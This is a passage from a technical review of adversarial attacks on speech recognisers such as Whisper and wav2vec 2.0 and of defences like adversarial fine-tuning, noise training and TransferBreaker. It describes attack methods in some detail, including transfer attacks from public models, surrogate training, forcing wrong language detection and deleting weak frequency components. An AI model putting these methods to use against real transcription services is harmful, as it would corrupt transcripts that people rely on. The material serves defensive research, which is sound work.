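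The size of the perturbation matters too. Huq and colleagues' recognisers performed about the same against one-step and 100-step attacks, but the perturbation limit was 250 times smaller than 0.01. Within such a small limit, the loss around each recording may be nearly linear after training, so a short attack would find about the same perturbation as a long one. A limit of 0.01 gives a long attack much more room to find a perturbation that a short one missed.

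### Louder attacks, untargeted attacks and added noise

The attacks used in training had limits between 0.0001 and 0.02. At a limit of 0.1, five times the largest of these, fine-tuning the recogniser gave no protection. The attacker got a target WER of 10% against the tuned recogniser and 16% against the undefended one. The output was therefore closer to the attacker's chosen text with the defence than without it, though a difference of six points on 100 recordings could be chance. Mądry and colleagues had seen something similar with handwritten digits, where accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded the limit used in training.

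A defender need not worry much about that case. If speech has a typical level of 0.05, a perturbation with every sample at 0.1 would be twice as strong as the speech, and anyone would hear that something was wrong with the recording. At a limit of 0.01, the perturbation would have at most a fifth of the speech's amplitude, an SNR of at least 14 dB. A listener would notice this too, so the frozen design's 25% WER was measured against a fairly loud attack.

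The 25% is too favourable in another respect, because the attacks in these tests were targeted. An untargeted attack at the same limit would probably have caused more errors in the transcript.

Joshi and colleagues describe attackers who compute gradients through the defence, but they never mention averaging those gradients over the random noise it adds, which leaves a further doubt about the results. In Olivier and Raj's tests, leaving out the averaging made the defence look better than it was. The omission probably matters more with seven steps than with 500, because the defence adds fresh noise at each step, and over a long attack some of the errors cancel. It might even explain part of the jump between the two columns. A test with 500 steps and averaging would resolve the doubt.

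The frozen design also makes about a quarter more errors in normal use, with a clean WER of 5.7% compared with 4.5% for the original recogniser. Many users might accept that from a defence that still transcribes three quarters of the words correctly under PGD-500.

### The cost of training on attacks

If seven steps teach too little, the obvious remedy is to train with more. The obstacle is computing time.

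In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) measured the cost on current models with ten-step attacks. They used about 30 hours of Polish speech and one fast consumer graphics card.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning, per epoch | Adversarial fine-tuning, per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Medium | 0.42 hours | 2.91 hours |
| wav2vec 2.0 (large) | 0.14 hours | 1.00 hour |

Each pass through the training data took about seven times as long with adversarial fine-tuning as with ordinary fine-tuning, and used little extra memory. Counting passes through the model would give an elevenfold increase. The actual increase was probably smaller because an attack step needs gradients for the recording but not for the model's parameters.

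Training that takes seven times as long is manageable for a small fine-tuning job. But at the same rate, 500 steps would take about 125 hours per epoch on Whisper-Medium, or three weeks for the four epochs that Nafez and colleagues normally used. A single epoch on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech would take more than five months. One-step training of the kind Sun and colleagues used takes only two or three times as long as ordinary training, which explains its appeal.

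Using louder perturbations in training can make up for running few attack steps, and it takes less compute than running more. Nafez and colleagues trained at an SNR of 22 dB and tested at 27 dB, so the training perturbations had nearly twice the amplitude of the test ones. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning clearly made the recognisers harder to attack. Under a white-box attack with 50 steps, WER in Polish and Portuguese was 54% to 62%, compared with 84% to 110% without fine-tuning. Those error rates are still high, and the attack used only a tenth as many steps as Joshi and colleagues did.

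The attacker needs much less computing time than the defender. At the speed of Carlini and Wagner's 2018 experiments, 500 steps take about six minutes, and an attacker has to run them only on the recordings that matter.

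## Training on ordinary noise, and how far it protects

Developers often add background noise, echo and small changes in speed to their training recordings so that a recogniser copes better with real rooms and speakers. This takes far less computation than adversarial training because it doesn't require computing attacks. It also seems to make some targeted attacks a little harder. But recognisers that handle ordinary noise very well still fail under perturbations too faint to hear.

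### The same recogniser with and without noise

Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained three versions of each of four recognisers from SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit. The first used 100 hours of clean LibriSpeech recordings. The second also used copies that were 5% faster or slower. The third kept the speed changes and added music, voices and other background sounds at random volumes, as well as echo on a tenth of the recordings.

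One recogniser was built on wav2vec 2.0, one was a Transformer and two were recurrent encoder-decoders. The two recurrent recognisers differed mainly in their language models and in how many word pieces they could output (5,000 or 1,000). Pizzi and colleagues attacked 300 recordings per recogniser with Carlini and Wagner's method, for up to 3,000 steps. The table compares the first version of each recogniser with the third.

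| Recogniser | WER on noisy speech | Attack success | Peak level of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | −35.4 → −35.4 dB |
| Recurrent, 5,000 pieces | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88% → 74% | −27.2 → −23.9 dB |
| Recurrent, 1,000 pieces | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98% → 96% | −42.0 → −37.7 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | −56.3 → −54.9 dB |

The two recurrent recognisers gained most. The attacker needed about 1.5 times the amplitude against one and 1.6 times against the other. Their handling of noise also improved most. The wav2vec recogniser, whose encoder had already learned from a large amount of speech, handled noise well from the start and gained nothing in either respect.

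Noise training adds no filter or randomness at recognition time, so an ordinary white-box attack already accounts for the whole defence. The test therefore avoids one common problem, but the attack may have been too short in one case. Against the recurrent recogniser with 5,000 pieces, it failed on 12% of recordings even without noise training, and it needed about 450 steps on average to first reach the target text, compared with about 20 against the Transformer. With more steps, some of the 14-point drop in success might disappear.

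The wav2vec result is stranger. The version trained with speed changes alone required a perturbation 5.8 dB louder than the clean-trained version did, but this advantage vanished when training also included noise and echo. If speed changes protected the recogniser, the version trained with all three should have kept most of the benefit. Perhaps two training runs of the same recogniser can differ by several decibels. In that case, the gains of 3 to 4 dB could also be partly luck, although both recurrent recognisers changed in the same direction, which is some reassurance.

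Even if the gains are real, a listener may not notice the difference. For the recogniser with 1,000 pieces, the perturbation's peak rose from 0.8% of the speech's peak to 1.3%, still less than half the level in Carlini and Wagner's original experiments. The choice of recogniser mattered far more than the training, as the easiest and hardest to attack differed by 29 dB.

Pizzi and colleagues' claim that noise-trained models were more robust "across the board" is too strong, given the wav2vec result. Their advice to use noise training as standard is still sensible, because the training helped with noisy speech and never made attacks much easier. They did not test untargeted attacks. In Olivier and Raj's earlier tests, DeepSpeech 2 with noise training alone still got about half the words wrong under faint untargeted attacks.

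### Whisper in loud noise and under faint attacks

Whisper copes with noise because OpenAI trained it on a wide variety of recordings, without adding noise to them. It is therefore a good test of whether robustness to noise, however a recogniser acquires it, carries over to attacks.

Olivier and Raj compared the Whisper models with a SpeechBrain Transformer trained only on LibriSpeech. They ran 200 steps of untargeted PGD on 75 recordings and a targeted attack on 17. The white noise in the table has an SNR of 0 dB, so it is as strong as the speech. All figures except those in the last two columns are WER in percent.

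| Model | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB | Targeted successes | Average SNR, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 75.9 | 17 of 17 | 37.0 dB |
| Whisper small, English | 1.9 | 46.1 | 53.9 | 67.2 | 14 of 17 | 40.0 dB |
| Whisper small, multilingual | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
| Whisper medium, English | 1.7 | 40.3 | 39.3 | 52.9 | 13 of 17 | 40.5 dB |
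| Whisper medium, multilingual | 1.5 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 49.5 | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
| Whisper large, multilingual | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

The small multilingual model is the closest to the SpeechBrain Transformer in size and clean accuracy. It made far fewer errors than the Transformer in white noise, but nearly the same number under PGD. For the large model, white noise as loud as the speech did about as much damage as an adversarial perturbation with a hundredth of that amplitude.

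The larger models resisted PGD better, but these figures are only lower limits on what an attacker can achieve. In tests that included Whisper-Medium, Nafez and colleagues found that their own version of PGD usually did more damage than standard PGD with 1,000 steps, so even five times as many steps would not show the most an attacker can achieve.

The targeted results look more like those of Pizzi and colleagues. The multilingual Whisper models in the table needed a perturbation 5 to 10 dB louder than the SpeechBrain model did. The English-only ones needed a quieter perturbation than the SpeechBrain model, although they handle white noise about as well as multilingual models of the same size. Something other than noise robustness must therefore explain the difference between the multilingual and English-only models, and Olivier and Raj suggest it could be training on many languages. The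 success counts are weak evidence on their own, since 9 out of 17 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 74%.

To get these results, Olivier and Raj had to change Carlini and Wagner's attack. It was particularly hard to make Whisper output the first word piece of the target, so they doubled that piece's weight in the loss. Without this change, Whisper would have looked more robust than it is.

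Multilingual Whisper can also be attacked through its language detection, a weakness unrelated to noise. Unless the user sets the language, the model first predicts it and then conditions the whole transcript on that prediction. Olivier and Raj used 30 steps of PGD to make the medium model predict the wrong language, with a perturbation at an SNR of 45 dB. The WER rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which made up little of Whisper's training data, and the transcripts were mostly a nonsensical mixture of two languages. The WER rose less for English and Italian. A single perturbation at about 40 dB, computed from 70 sentences, raised the WER on new recordings by 20 to 40 points. Setting the language by hand should stop this particular attack.

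### The average direction and the worst one

A little algebra helps to explain how a recogniser can improve so much against noise and so little against attacks. Close to any one recording, a recogniser behaves roughly like a linear map from changes in the $N$ audio samples to changes in its output scores. The map has $N$ perpendicular input directions, each with its own sensitivity $\sigma_i$. For a perturbation of norm $r$, the largest possible change in the scores and the typical change under random noise are

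$$\text{attack: } r\,\sigma_{\max}, \qquad \text{noise: } r\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2}.$$

An attacker puts the whole perturbation into the direction where the model is most sensitive, while random noise spreads evenly over all directions. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 1 in 1,000 directions and 0 in the rest, and training on noise lowers 999 of those sensitivities to 0.1. The effect of noise falls almost tenfold, but the best attack works exactly as well as before. More training on noise is unlikely to lower the remaining sensitivity much, because random noise hardly ever points in that direction.

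If training lowered all the sensitivities by the same factor, the recogniser would gain as many decibels of tolerance to attacks as to noise. Real training probably does something in between, which would fit the modest gains of the recurrent recognisers.

The formulas also give a rough estimate of the gap between noise and attacks. If the model had only one sensitive direction, noise would need $\sqrt{N}$ times the norm of an attack to do the same damage, or about 50 dB more for seven seconds of speech. The gap for the large Whisper model was about 40 dB. However, noise as loud as the speech is far too loud for a linear approximation to hold, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

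Whisper already handles ordinary noise well, and more noise training can improve it further. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) reports substantial gains on noisy Javanese and Sundanese speech, particularly with the larger models. The algebra does not imply similar gains against an attacker.

### A wider comparison

Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, tested many more recognisers in 114 conditions, including noise, echo, accents and untargeted attacks. They concluded that the models most robust to ordinary disturbances were only mediocre under attack, and that wav2vec models were the most robust to attacks on individual recordings.

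The figures below show how much each disturbance raised the WER, in percentage points. The attack figures are averages over SNRs from 10 to 40 dB, and the white-noise figures are adjusted for how badly the noise degrades the sound. TEDLIUM is a collection of TED talks.

| Model | White noise, LibriSpeech | Universal attack, LibriSpeech | PGD, LibriSpeech | PGD, TEDLIUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 3.5 | 3.4 | 43.6 | 63.6 |
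| Canary (Nvidia) | 2.7 | 7.7 | 61.7 | – |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 28.2 | 29.0 | 44.3 | 17.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, "robust" version | 15.1 | 45.8 | 61.0 | 17.9 |

On LibriSpeech, Whisper and the ordinary wav2vec model did equally well under PGD, despite an eightfold difference in white noise. Wav2vec's advantage comes entirely from the TED talks. An increase of 18 points, averaged over attacks as loud as 10 dB, is surprisingly small for an undefended recogniser, and the attack may have worked badly there.

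The "robust" version of wav2vec was trained on 63,000 hours of audio, compared with 960 for the ordinary version. It handled white noise much better, but on LibriSpeech it was clearly worse under both kinds of attack.

The universal attack had little effect on Whisper. A perturbation that has to work on every recording cannot exploit the most sensitive direction of each one, so it may act more like ordinary noise. But another universal attack, the sound that makes Whisper output no transcript, almost always works.

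### Pretraining and attacks that transfer

Another way to get a recogniser that handles noise well is to start from an encoder like that of wav2vec 2.0, which learned from recordings without transcripts (self-supervised pretraining). Training the recogniser then takes little transcribed speech, but this approach has a drawback that does not show up in tests on a single model.

Perturbations computed for one recogniser usually have little effect on another. When Olivier and Raj computed PGD perturbations at 25 dB on a Transformer and applied them to a recurrent encoder-decoder, the WER was only 14%, but between two recognisers fine-tuned from the same wav2vec encoder it was 80% to 84%. Targeted attacks also transferred in part between these two. The WER measured against the attacker's target text, where lower means a more successful attack, was 48% in one direction and 61% in the other, compared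 with 86% or more between models without this pretraining.

An attacker does not even need a finished recogniser. Olivier and Raj took the pretrained encoder $c$ alone and looked for the perturbation that changed its output most,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \|c(x+\delta) - c(x)\|_2^2,$$

which requires no transcript. At 30 dB, this raised the WER of one recogniser built on that encoder from 3.5% to 48.8%. Recognisers that did not share the encoder were almost unaffected.

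Shared weights only partly explain why these attacks transfer between models. Targeted perturbations computed on the large wav2vec model also partly worked on the smaller one, with a target WER of 63%, although the two models have different designs and started from different weights. Olivier and Raj therefore suspect that the pretraining method itself contributes. A company that fine-tunes a public encoder may gain little protection from keeping its own recogniser secret.

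### Training on several tasks at once

Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, tried to make the encoder itself harder to attack by training it for several tasks together. Their recogniser had one shared encoder and up to three output networks, or heads. A CTC head and a decoder each produced a transcript, and a third head guessed whether the speaker had an American or an Indian accent. The training loss was a weighted sum,

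$$L = \lambda_A\big[\lambda_C L_{\text{CTC}} + (1-\lambda_C) L_{\text{decoder}}\big] + (1-\lambda_A) L_{\text{accent}}.$$

They ran targeted PGD on about 1,000 Common Voice recordings. The table shows target WER in percent, which a defender wants high.

| Heads in training | Heads in recognition | PGD-500 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | CTC | 38 | 7 |
| Decoder | Decoder | 93 | 50 |
| CTC and decoder | Both | 62 | 20 |
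| CTC and decoder | Decoder | 100 | 63 |
| Decoder and accent | Decoder | 98 | 58 |
| All three | Decoder | 101 | 67 |

Training all three heads raised the target WER under the longer attack by 17 points over the decoder alone, and it adds no work at recognition time. Many recognisers combine the CTC and decoder scores, but when Das and Chau did this, the attacker could control the whole transcript through the CTC head, and the result was much worse than with the decoder alone. They recommend training with the CTC head but not using it for recognition. They think it is vulnerable because CTC models tend to put nearly all their confidence in single moments of a recording.

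Studies disagree on whether CTC models are weaker in general. Shah and colleagues found that they resisted untargeted attacks better than encoder-decoders, while Olivier and Raj found the opposite. The recognisers in those comparisons differed in many other ways, so the type of output may not have been the cause.

The attacks in *Hear No Evil* were fairly loud, with a norm limit of 2, which would be an SNR of 20 dB for the ten-second recording in the certification example. But the target WER of the best model was still falling when the attack stopped, from 74% at 1,500 steps to 67% at 2,000. The attack also used only the heads that produce the final transcript. A white-box attacker could also compute gradients through the discarded CTC head, which is easy to steer and shares its encoder with the decoder, and this might produce the target text sooner.

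## Defending a recogniser fine-tuned from a public model

Many organisations fine-tune a public model such as Whisper on their own recordings and keep the result private. An attacker can still download the public original and use it for a transfer attack.

Until about 2022, targeted attacks computed on one recogniser looked unlikely to work on another. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* lists six factors that keep them from transferring, including recurrent layers and the choice of vocabulary. Olivier and Raj, however, suspected that self-supervised pretraining makes transfer easier. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) computed targeted perturbations at 30 dB on two public models together, wav2vec 2.0 and the similar HuBERT, and tried them on twelve other recognisers. The target WER was between 19% and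 50% on six of these, all pretrained on similar audiobook recordings, and above 92% on the four without self-supervised pretraining. They also compared wav2vec models of the same design with and without pretraining. Attacks transferred only between the pretrained ones, which is good evidence that pretraining itself makes transfer easier.

### What a private model inherits

A fine-tuned model shares even more with its public original, because it starts from the same weights. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-Medium, Whisper-Large-V3-Turbo, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 and MMS-1B, a recogniser for more than 1,000 languages. They trained each on about 30 hours of Common Voice recordings in Polish, Portuguese or Arabic, and tested on about four hours per language. They computed untargeted attacks in 50 steps on the public original, without querying the private model. At an SNR of 27 dB or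 more, the perturbation had at most 4.5% of the speech's amplitude and might be audible as a faint hiss in pauses.

These attacks raised the average WER of the private models from 16.4% to 92.6%. Nafez and colleagues call this close to white-box strength, but they report no white-box attack on a model with ordinary fine-tuning. The same attacks produced an average WER of 136% on the public originals, so they probably lose some strength in transfer, though the difference hardly matters to a user.

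The type of error depends on the recogniser. Whisper tends to repeat or invent text. For a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late, it output only a subtitling credit and a message thanking the audience for watching. The CTC models got individual letters wrong and broke words into fragments.

More fine-tuning data helps only slightly. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. Increasing the data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the WER under attack by only four or five points, to about 82%. Ordinary recordings contain no adversarial perturbations, so fine-tuning on them does not directly train a model to resist them.

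### Why ordinary adversarial fine-tuning falls short

Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning computes attacks on the private model during training. It lowered the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 42.8%, but raised the WER on clean audio from 16.4% to 20.3%.

Nafez and colleagues think that this training tries to do too much. Let $L_t$ be the loss of the private model and $L_b$ that of the public one. If no sample may change by more than a small $\epsilon$, a white-box attacker can raise the private model's loss by about

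$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla L_t\|_1,$$

while an attacker who has only the public model moves each sample in the direction that its gradient suggests, and gains about

$$\epsilon\,\nabla L_t \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L_b).$$

Suppose a recording has two samples, the private model's gradient is $(3, -1)$, and the public model's gradient is positive for both samples. The white-box attack raises the loss by $4\epsilon$ and the transferred attack raises it by $2\epsilon$. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning has to shrink the whole gradient. Against the transferred attack, it would be enough to change the gradient to $(2, -2)$, which reduces that attack's effect on the loss to zero.

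On this account, much of ordinary adversarial fine-tuning trains the model to resist changes in directions that the attacker cannot find. A recogniser has little capacity to spare for this, since it must produce a long sequence and, in Whisper's case, choose each token from more than 50,000. The results are consistent with this explanation. For Whisper-Medium in Polish, doubling ordinary adversarial fine-tuning from four epochs to eight lowered the WER under attack only from 44.0% to 41.5%, while four epochs of training on attacks against the public model lowered it to 22.4%.

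The risk of this shortcut is that the model can become harder to attack through the public original without becoming less sensitive overall. In the example, with a gradient of $(2, -2)$, the white-box attack still raises the loss by $4\epsilon$, as before.

### The three parts of TransferBreaker

TransferBreaker starts with this cheaper kind of training, using attacks on the public model, which stays frozen. The second part adds attacks that mix the gradients of both models. At step $j$ of $n$, the attack follows the direction

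$$(1-w_j)\,u_b + w_j\,u_t, \qquad w_j = 0.5\, j/n,$$

where $u_b$ and $u_t$ are the public and private gradients, scaled to the same size. With ten steps, the private model's share rises from 5% to 50%. The aim is to find perturbations that work on both models, since these are the most likely to work on other close relatives too. A virtual coin toss decides which of the two kinds of attack the model sees at each training step.

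The third part penalises shifts in the encoder's output. If $h_t$ and $h_b$ are the encoder outputs of the private and public models and $d$ is their number of elements, the whole training loss is

$$L_t(x) + 4\,L_t(x+\delta) + \frac{2.5}{d}\,\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\|_2^2.$$

The last term pulls the private model's encoding of attacked speech towards the public model's encoding of the clean recording. The public model is frozen, which prevents the encoder from making the penalty zero by giving every recording the same encoding. Using the private model's own clean encoding as a temporarily fixed reference also prevents this, but it worked less well. For Whisper-Medium in Polish, the WER under attack was 26.6% with this reference and 24.2% with the public model's encoding.

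Jayawardena and colleagues had already used this idea in *Self-Supervised Fine-Tuning of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems against Signal Processing Attacks* (2024), training Whisper to bring its encodings of attacked speech closer to the original model's encodings of clean speech. They retrained only the encoder's two convolutional layers and used a detector to send ordinary recordings to the unmodified Whisper.

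Across all four models and three languages, TransferBreaker lowered the average WER under attack to 27.8%, with a clean WER of 18.9%. It beat ordinary adversarial fine-tuning on both measures, but each epoch takes about 1.8 times as long. Users still get about 15% more errors in normal use than with ordinary fine-tuning. In Finnish, the WER under attack fell from 96.3% to 26.0% with only about 2.5 hours of training speech.

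Training with TransferBreaker also seems to help a little with everyday disturbances. In babble noise at 15 dB, wav2vec's WER on Polish was 20.7% with TransferBreaker and 22.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, although the TransferBreaker model was worse on clean speech. Results were similar for telephone-style compression. The benefit seems to be mainly one-way, because training on noise does little against untargeted attacks.

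### An attacker who trains a copy

An attacker who knows about TransferBreaker can download the same public model, apply the same method with other recordings, and attack the resulting surrogate instead of the original. Nafez and colleagues tested this attack using a public collection of audiobooks. For Whisper-Medium, wav2vec and MMS-1B in Polish and Portuguese, it raised the WER to between 37% and 49%.

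The table gives averages over these six combinations of model and language, in percent.

| Fine-tuning | Clean WER | Attack on the public original | Attack on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.9 | 91.4 | – |
| Ordinary adversarial | 17.2 | 37.6 | 45.0 |
| Public-model attacks only | 15.2 | 23.0 | 56.7 |
| Public-model attacks and penalty | 15.2 | 21.2 | 56.0 |
| Public-model and mixed attacks | 15.9 | 26.6 | 44.5 |
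| Full TransferBreaker | 15.8 | 24.0 | 43.1 |

Training on public-model attacks alone does slightly better than the full method against an attacker who uses the public original, but nearly 12 points worse than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning against one who uses a surrogate. We would expect this from the two-sample example, because the surrogate's gradient turns away from the public model's in much the same way as the private model's does. Training on mixed attacks recovers most of the loss, but does slightly worse against the attacker who uses the public original.

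The full method's lead over ordinary adversarial fine-tuning shrinks from about 14 points to two once the attacker trains a surrogate, and the remaining difference may not be real. Nafez and colleagues give no error bars because repeating the training would have taken too much compute, and one of their side experiments suggests that the results vary. In that experiment, they compared the normal schedule with a reversed one and with giving the two gradients equal weight at every step. For Whisper-Medium in Polish, the WER under the surrogate attack was 49.0% with equal weights, 44.8% with the reversed schedule and 44.1% with the normal one. Opposite schedules are unlikely to both beat equal weights by over four points for a systematic reason, so some of that gap is probably chance.

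Training the surrogate is not much of an obstacle either, since four epochs of TransferBreaker on Whisper-Medium took about 21 hours on one consumer graphics card.

Nafez and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing more about the private model. The next table shows the WER of models trained with TransferBreaker.

| What the attacker uses | Whisper-Medium, Polish | wav2vec, Polish | Whisper-Medium, Portuguese | wav2vec, Portuguese |
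|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public original | 24.2 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 32.7 |
| Surrogate trained on audiobooks | 44.1 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Surrogate trained on the defender's data | 48.6 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| The private model itself | 57.5 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 61.0 |

The attacker gains by far the most, 16 to 23 points, by moving from the public original to the first surrogate. Keeping the training data secret gives the defender only about 4.5 points more protection. Keeping the parameters secret also helps somewhat, because attacks built on a surrogate that differs from the private model only in its random seed still fall eight or nine points short of a white-box attack.

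Under the white-box attack, TransferBreaker and ordinary adversarial fine-tuning were within 0.6 points of each other in all four cases. Training on public-model attacks alone was six to nine points worse. These attacks ran for 50 steps, a tenth as many as the longest in the 2022 Conformer experiments, so the white-box figures may be too low.

### Stronger attacks and added filters

Nafez and colleagues tested TransferBreaker against seven other attacks computed on the public original. One was plain PGD with 1,000 steps. Another, from *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR* (2024), concentrated the perturbation on the parts of a recording that contain speech. That paper still described transfer attacks on models such as Whisper as unexplored. Overall, the most effective attack shifted, stretched or filtered the recording slightly at each step to keep the perturbation from depending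 too closely on the public model. It raised the WER by 1.4 to 3.2 points compared with the standard test.

The largest increase in any one case came from 1,000-step PGD, which raised Whisper-Medium's WER in Portuguese from 21.7% to 25.3%. The headline figure of 27.8% is therefore slightly too favourable, but none of these attacks comes close to undoing the defence. A stricter test would use the most damaging attack for each recording, but Nafez and colleagues don't report that result for the whole set.

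More steps don't necessarily make a transferred attack stronger, because the perturbation can become too specific to the attacker's model. Olivier and colleagues ran 10,000 steps but used a third model to choose which version of the perturbation to keep. They also left on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Without dropout, the attack converged faster on the public models but no longer transferred.

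For the surrogate attack, Nafez and colleagues tried combining six checkpoints from the surrogate's training, which took about twelve times as much computation and raised the WER by only about two points. But checkpoints from one training process probably resemble each other closely, so several surrogates trained on different data would be a harder test. Transfer attacks are also still improving. In *Time Shuffle* (2026), Deng, Ye and colleagues shuffle tiny segments of sound within each phoneme while computing the gradient, and report about 23% better transfer between speech recognisers.

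The tests don't cover targeted attacks or attackers who query the private service, as many real attackers could. A model that kept the correct transcript under every allowed perturbation would also stop targeted attacks, but a WER of 43% is far too high to meet that condition.

Filtering the audio before it reaches the private model worked much less well than retraining. Nafez and colleagues tested two filters in front of an ordinary fine-tuned Whisper-Medium: the diffusion purifier of Kühne and colleagues and the speech denoiser CleanUNet. The figures are WER in percent.

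| Defence | Clean, Polish | Attacked, Polish | Clean, Portuguese | Attacked, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 86.7 | 12.5 | 83.6 |
| CleanUNet | 10.9 | 64.2 | 14.2 | 62.5 |
| Diffusion purifier | 23.1 | 51.8 | 29.4 | 54.4 |
| Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | 12.9 | 44.0 | 16.1 | 42.9 |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0 | 24.2 | 15.1 | 21.7 |

The purifier more than doubled the errors on ordinary speech, though one trained on Polish sentences would probably do better. However, the attacker did not account for either filter.

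### Making a shared model robust once

All these defences repeat the adversarial training for every new private model. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) tried to do this training only once, before the model's use is known. Three of them also worked on TransferBreaker. In their setting, a large pretrained speech model stays frozen, and each new task requires training only a weighted mixture of its layers and a simple linear classifier.

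A perturbation can change the classifier's answer only if it moves the mixture $z$ across a decision boundary. The answer is therefore safe whenever

$$\|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\|_2 < m(x),$$

where $m(x)$ is the distance from $z(x)$ to the nearest boundary. One can make the left side smaller or the right side larger, and the method does both.

The first stage runs ten-step attacks on 100 hours of untranscribed speech and trains the model so that its internal layers change as little as possible. Later tasks use a weighted mixture of these layers. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the mixture cannot change more than the layer that changes most. Training therefore concentrates on the layers that change most, which protects every possible mixture. A second loss term keeps the encodings of clean speech close to the original ones. Without this term, the layers changed even less under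 attack, but clean accuracy fell by another 19 points, because a model can also become stable by discarding useful information.

The second stage trains the classifier to place its boundaries further from the training examples. It uses only ordinary recordings, so there is no need to generate attacks for each new task.

Mousavi and colleagues tested four tasks: keyword spotting, intent classification (identifying the purpose of a spoken command), speaker identification and emotion recognition. Only the first two depend on recognising words. None of the four produces a transcript, so the table shows accuracy in percent instead of word error rates. The results are for wav2vec 2.0, first on clean speech and then under white-box attacks at 30 dB.

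| Task | No defence | Both stages | Full adversarial training for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | 95.2 / 5.5 | 92.3 / 67.4 | 91.0 / 82.9 |
| Intent classification | 94.1 / 2.7 | 91.6 / 66.7 | 90.8 / 77.5 |
| Speaker identification | 87.6 / 0.5 | 83.6 / 37.7 | 82.1 / 53.0 |
| Emotion recognition | 67.5 / 0.8 | 64.0 / 29.6 | 62.6 / 38.7 |

The shared defence recovers much of the lost accuracy, but full adversarial training for each task is clearly better under attack. Preparing the shared model took 18.9 hours of computing on one graphics card, and each task then took 0.37 hours, compared with 10.7 hours per task for full adversarial training. The shared approach therefore takes less total computing time from the second task onwards.

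These tests are stricter than those of TransferBreaker in one way, because Mousavi and colleagues ran four attacks on every recording, two of them designed for this defence, and counted an answer as correct only if it stayed correct under all four. They also checked that more attack steps did not lower the accuracy further. Since the attacker could read the whole model, the protection doesn't depend on keeping any part of the model secret.

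The method is much less certain to help a recogniser that transcribes sentences. In these classifiers, which use every layer, stabilising only the last layer gave about half the benefit of stabilising them all. Whisper's decoder reads only the encoder's final output, so TransferBreaker's penalty, which acts only on that output, may already provide most of the benefit of stabilisation there.

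## Attacks that are not small additions to the waveform

Most of the defences so far assume that an attacker adds a faint signal to a recording. Adversarial training and smoothing certificates both set a limit on the size of that signal. But an attacker can also delete parts of the sound, or rebuild the whole recording from a slightly altered description of it. AudioShield rebuilds the recording, and simple filters hardly affected it. In 2026 a similar attack on Whisper was also highly effective against adversarially trained models, although the comparison with older attacks was not entirely fair.

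### Large changes that nobody hears

One can describe any altered recording $x'$ as an addition, by writing $x' = x + \delta$ with $\delta = x' - x$. The trouble is that the size of $\delta$ is a poor guide to what a listener hears. Delay a 1 kHz tone by half a millisecond, which is half a cycle, and it sounds the same. But every sample has changed sign, so $\delta = -2x$ and

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|2x\|_2} \approx -6 \text{ dB}.$$

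By this measure, the perturbation is twice as strong as the tone. Raising the size limit to cover such changes would not work, because an attacker can delete a recording with a perturbation at 0 dB, and no recogniser can transcribe silence.

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses SNR instead of limits on the change to each sample, because the ear responds to energy. SNR works better for added noise but does not help with the delayed tone. A vocoder causes the same problem on a larger scale, since its output can sound like the original even when the waveforms do not line up. Jin and colleagues therefore did not report SNR for AudioShield and relied on listeners and an automatic quality score.

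### Deleting the weak parts of a recording

Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, introduced an attack that adds nothing. They named it after a town in Florida, which a recogniser output when given the words "no evil". The attack splits a recording into frequency components $f_k$, deletes those weaker than a threshold $T$ and rebuilds the sound from the rest:

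$$f'_k = \begin{cases} f_k & \text{if } |f_k| \ge T, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

One attack removes the weak components of a recording, those below a chosen threshold. The idea is that listeners barely notice these components, while recognisers have learned to depend on them. The attack requires no gradients or knowledge of the recogniser, and an attacker who can submit recordings needs at most 15 tries to find a suitable threshold.

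In tests on single words, five recognisers, two of them from Google, got at least 85% of the words wrong with less distortion than an old mobile phone codec causes. White noise caused errors in only 35% of recordings, even though it lowered an automatic quality score to 1.06 out of 5.

In a telephone test with 61 people, average accuracy fell from 98% for untouched speech to 90% for altered speech. Abdullah and colleagues call this difference not significant, but they had set a strict threshold of 1%. With a p-value of 0.024, it would be significant at the usual threshold of 5%.

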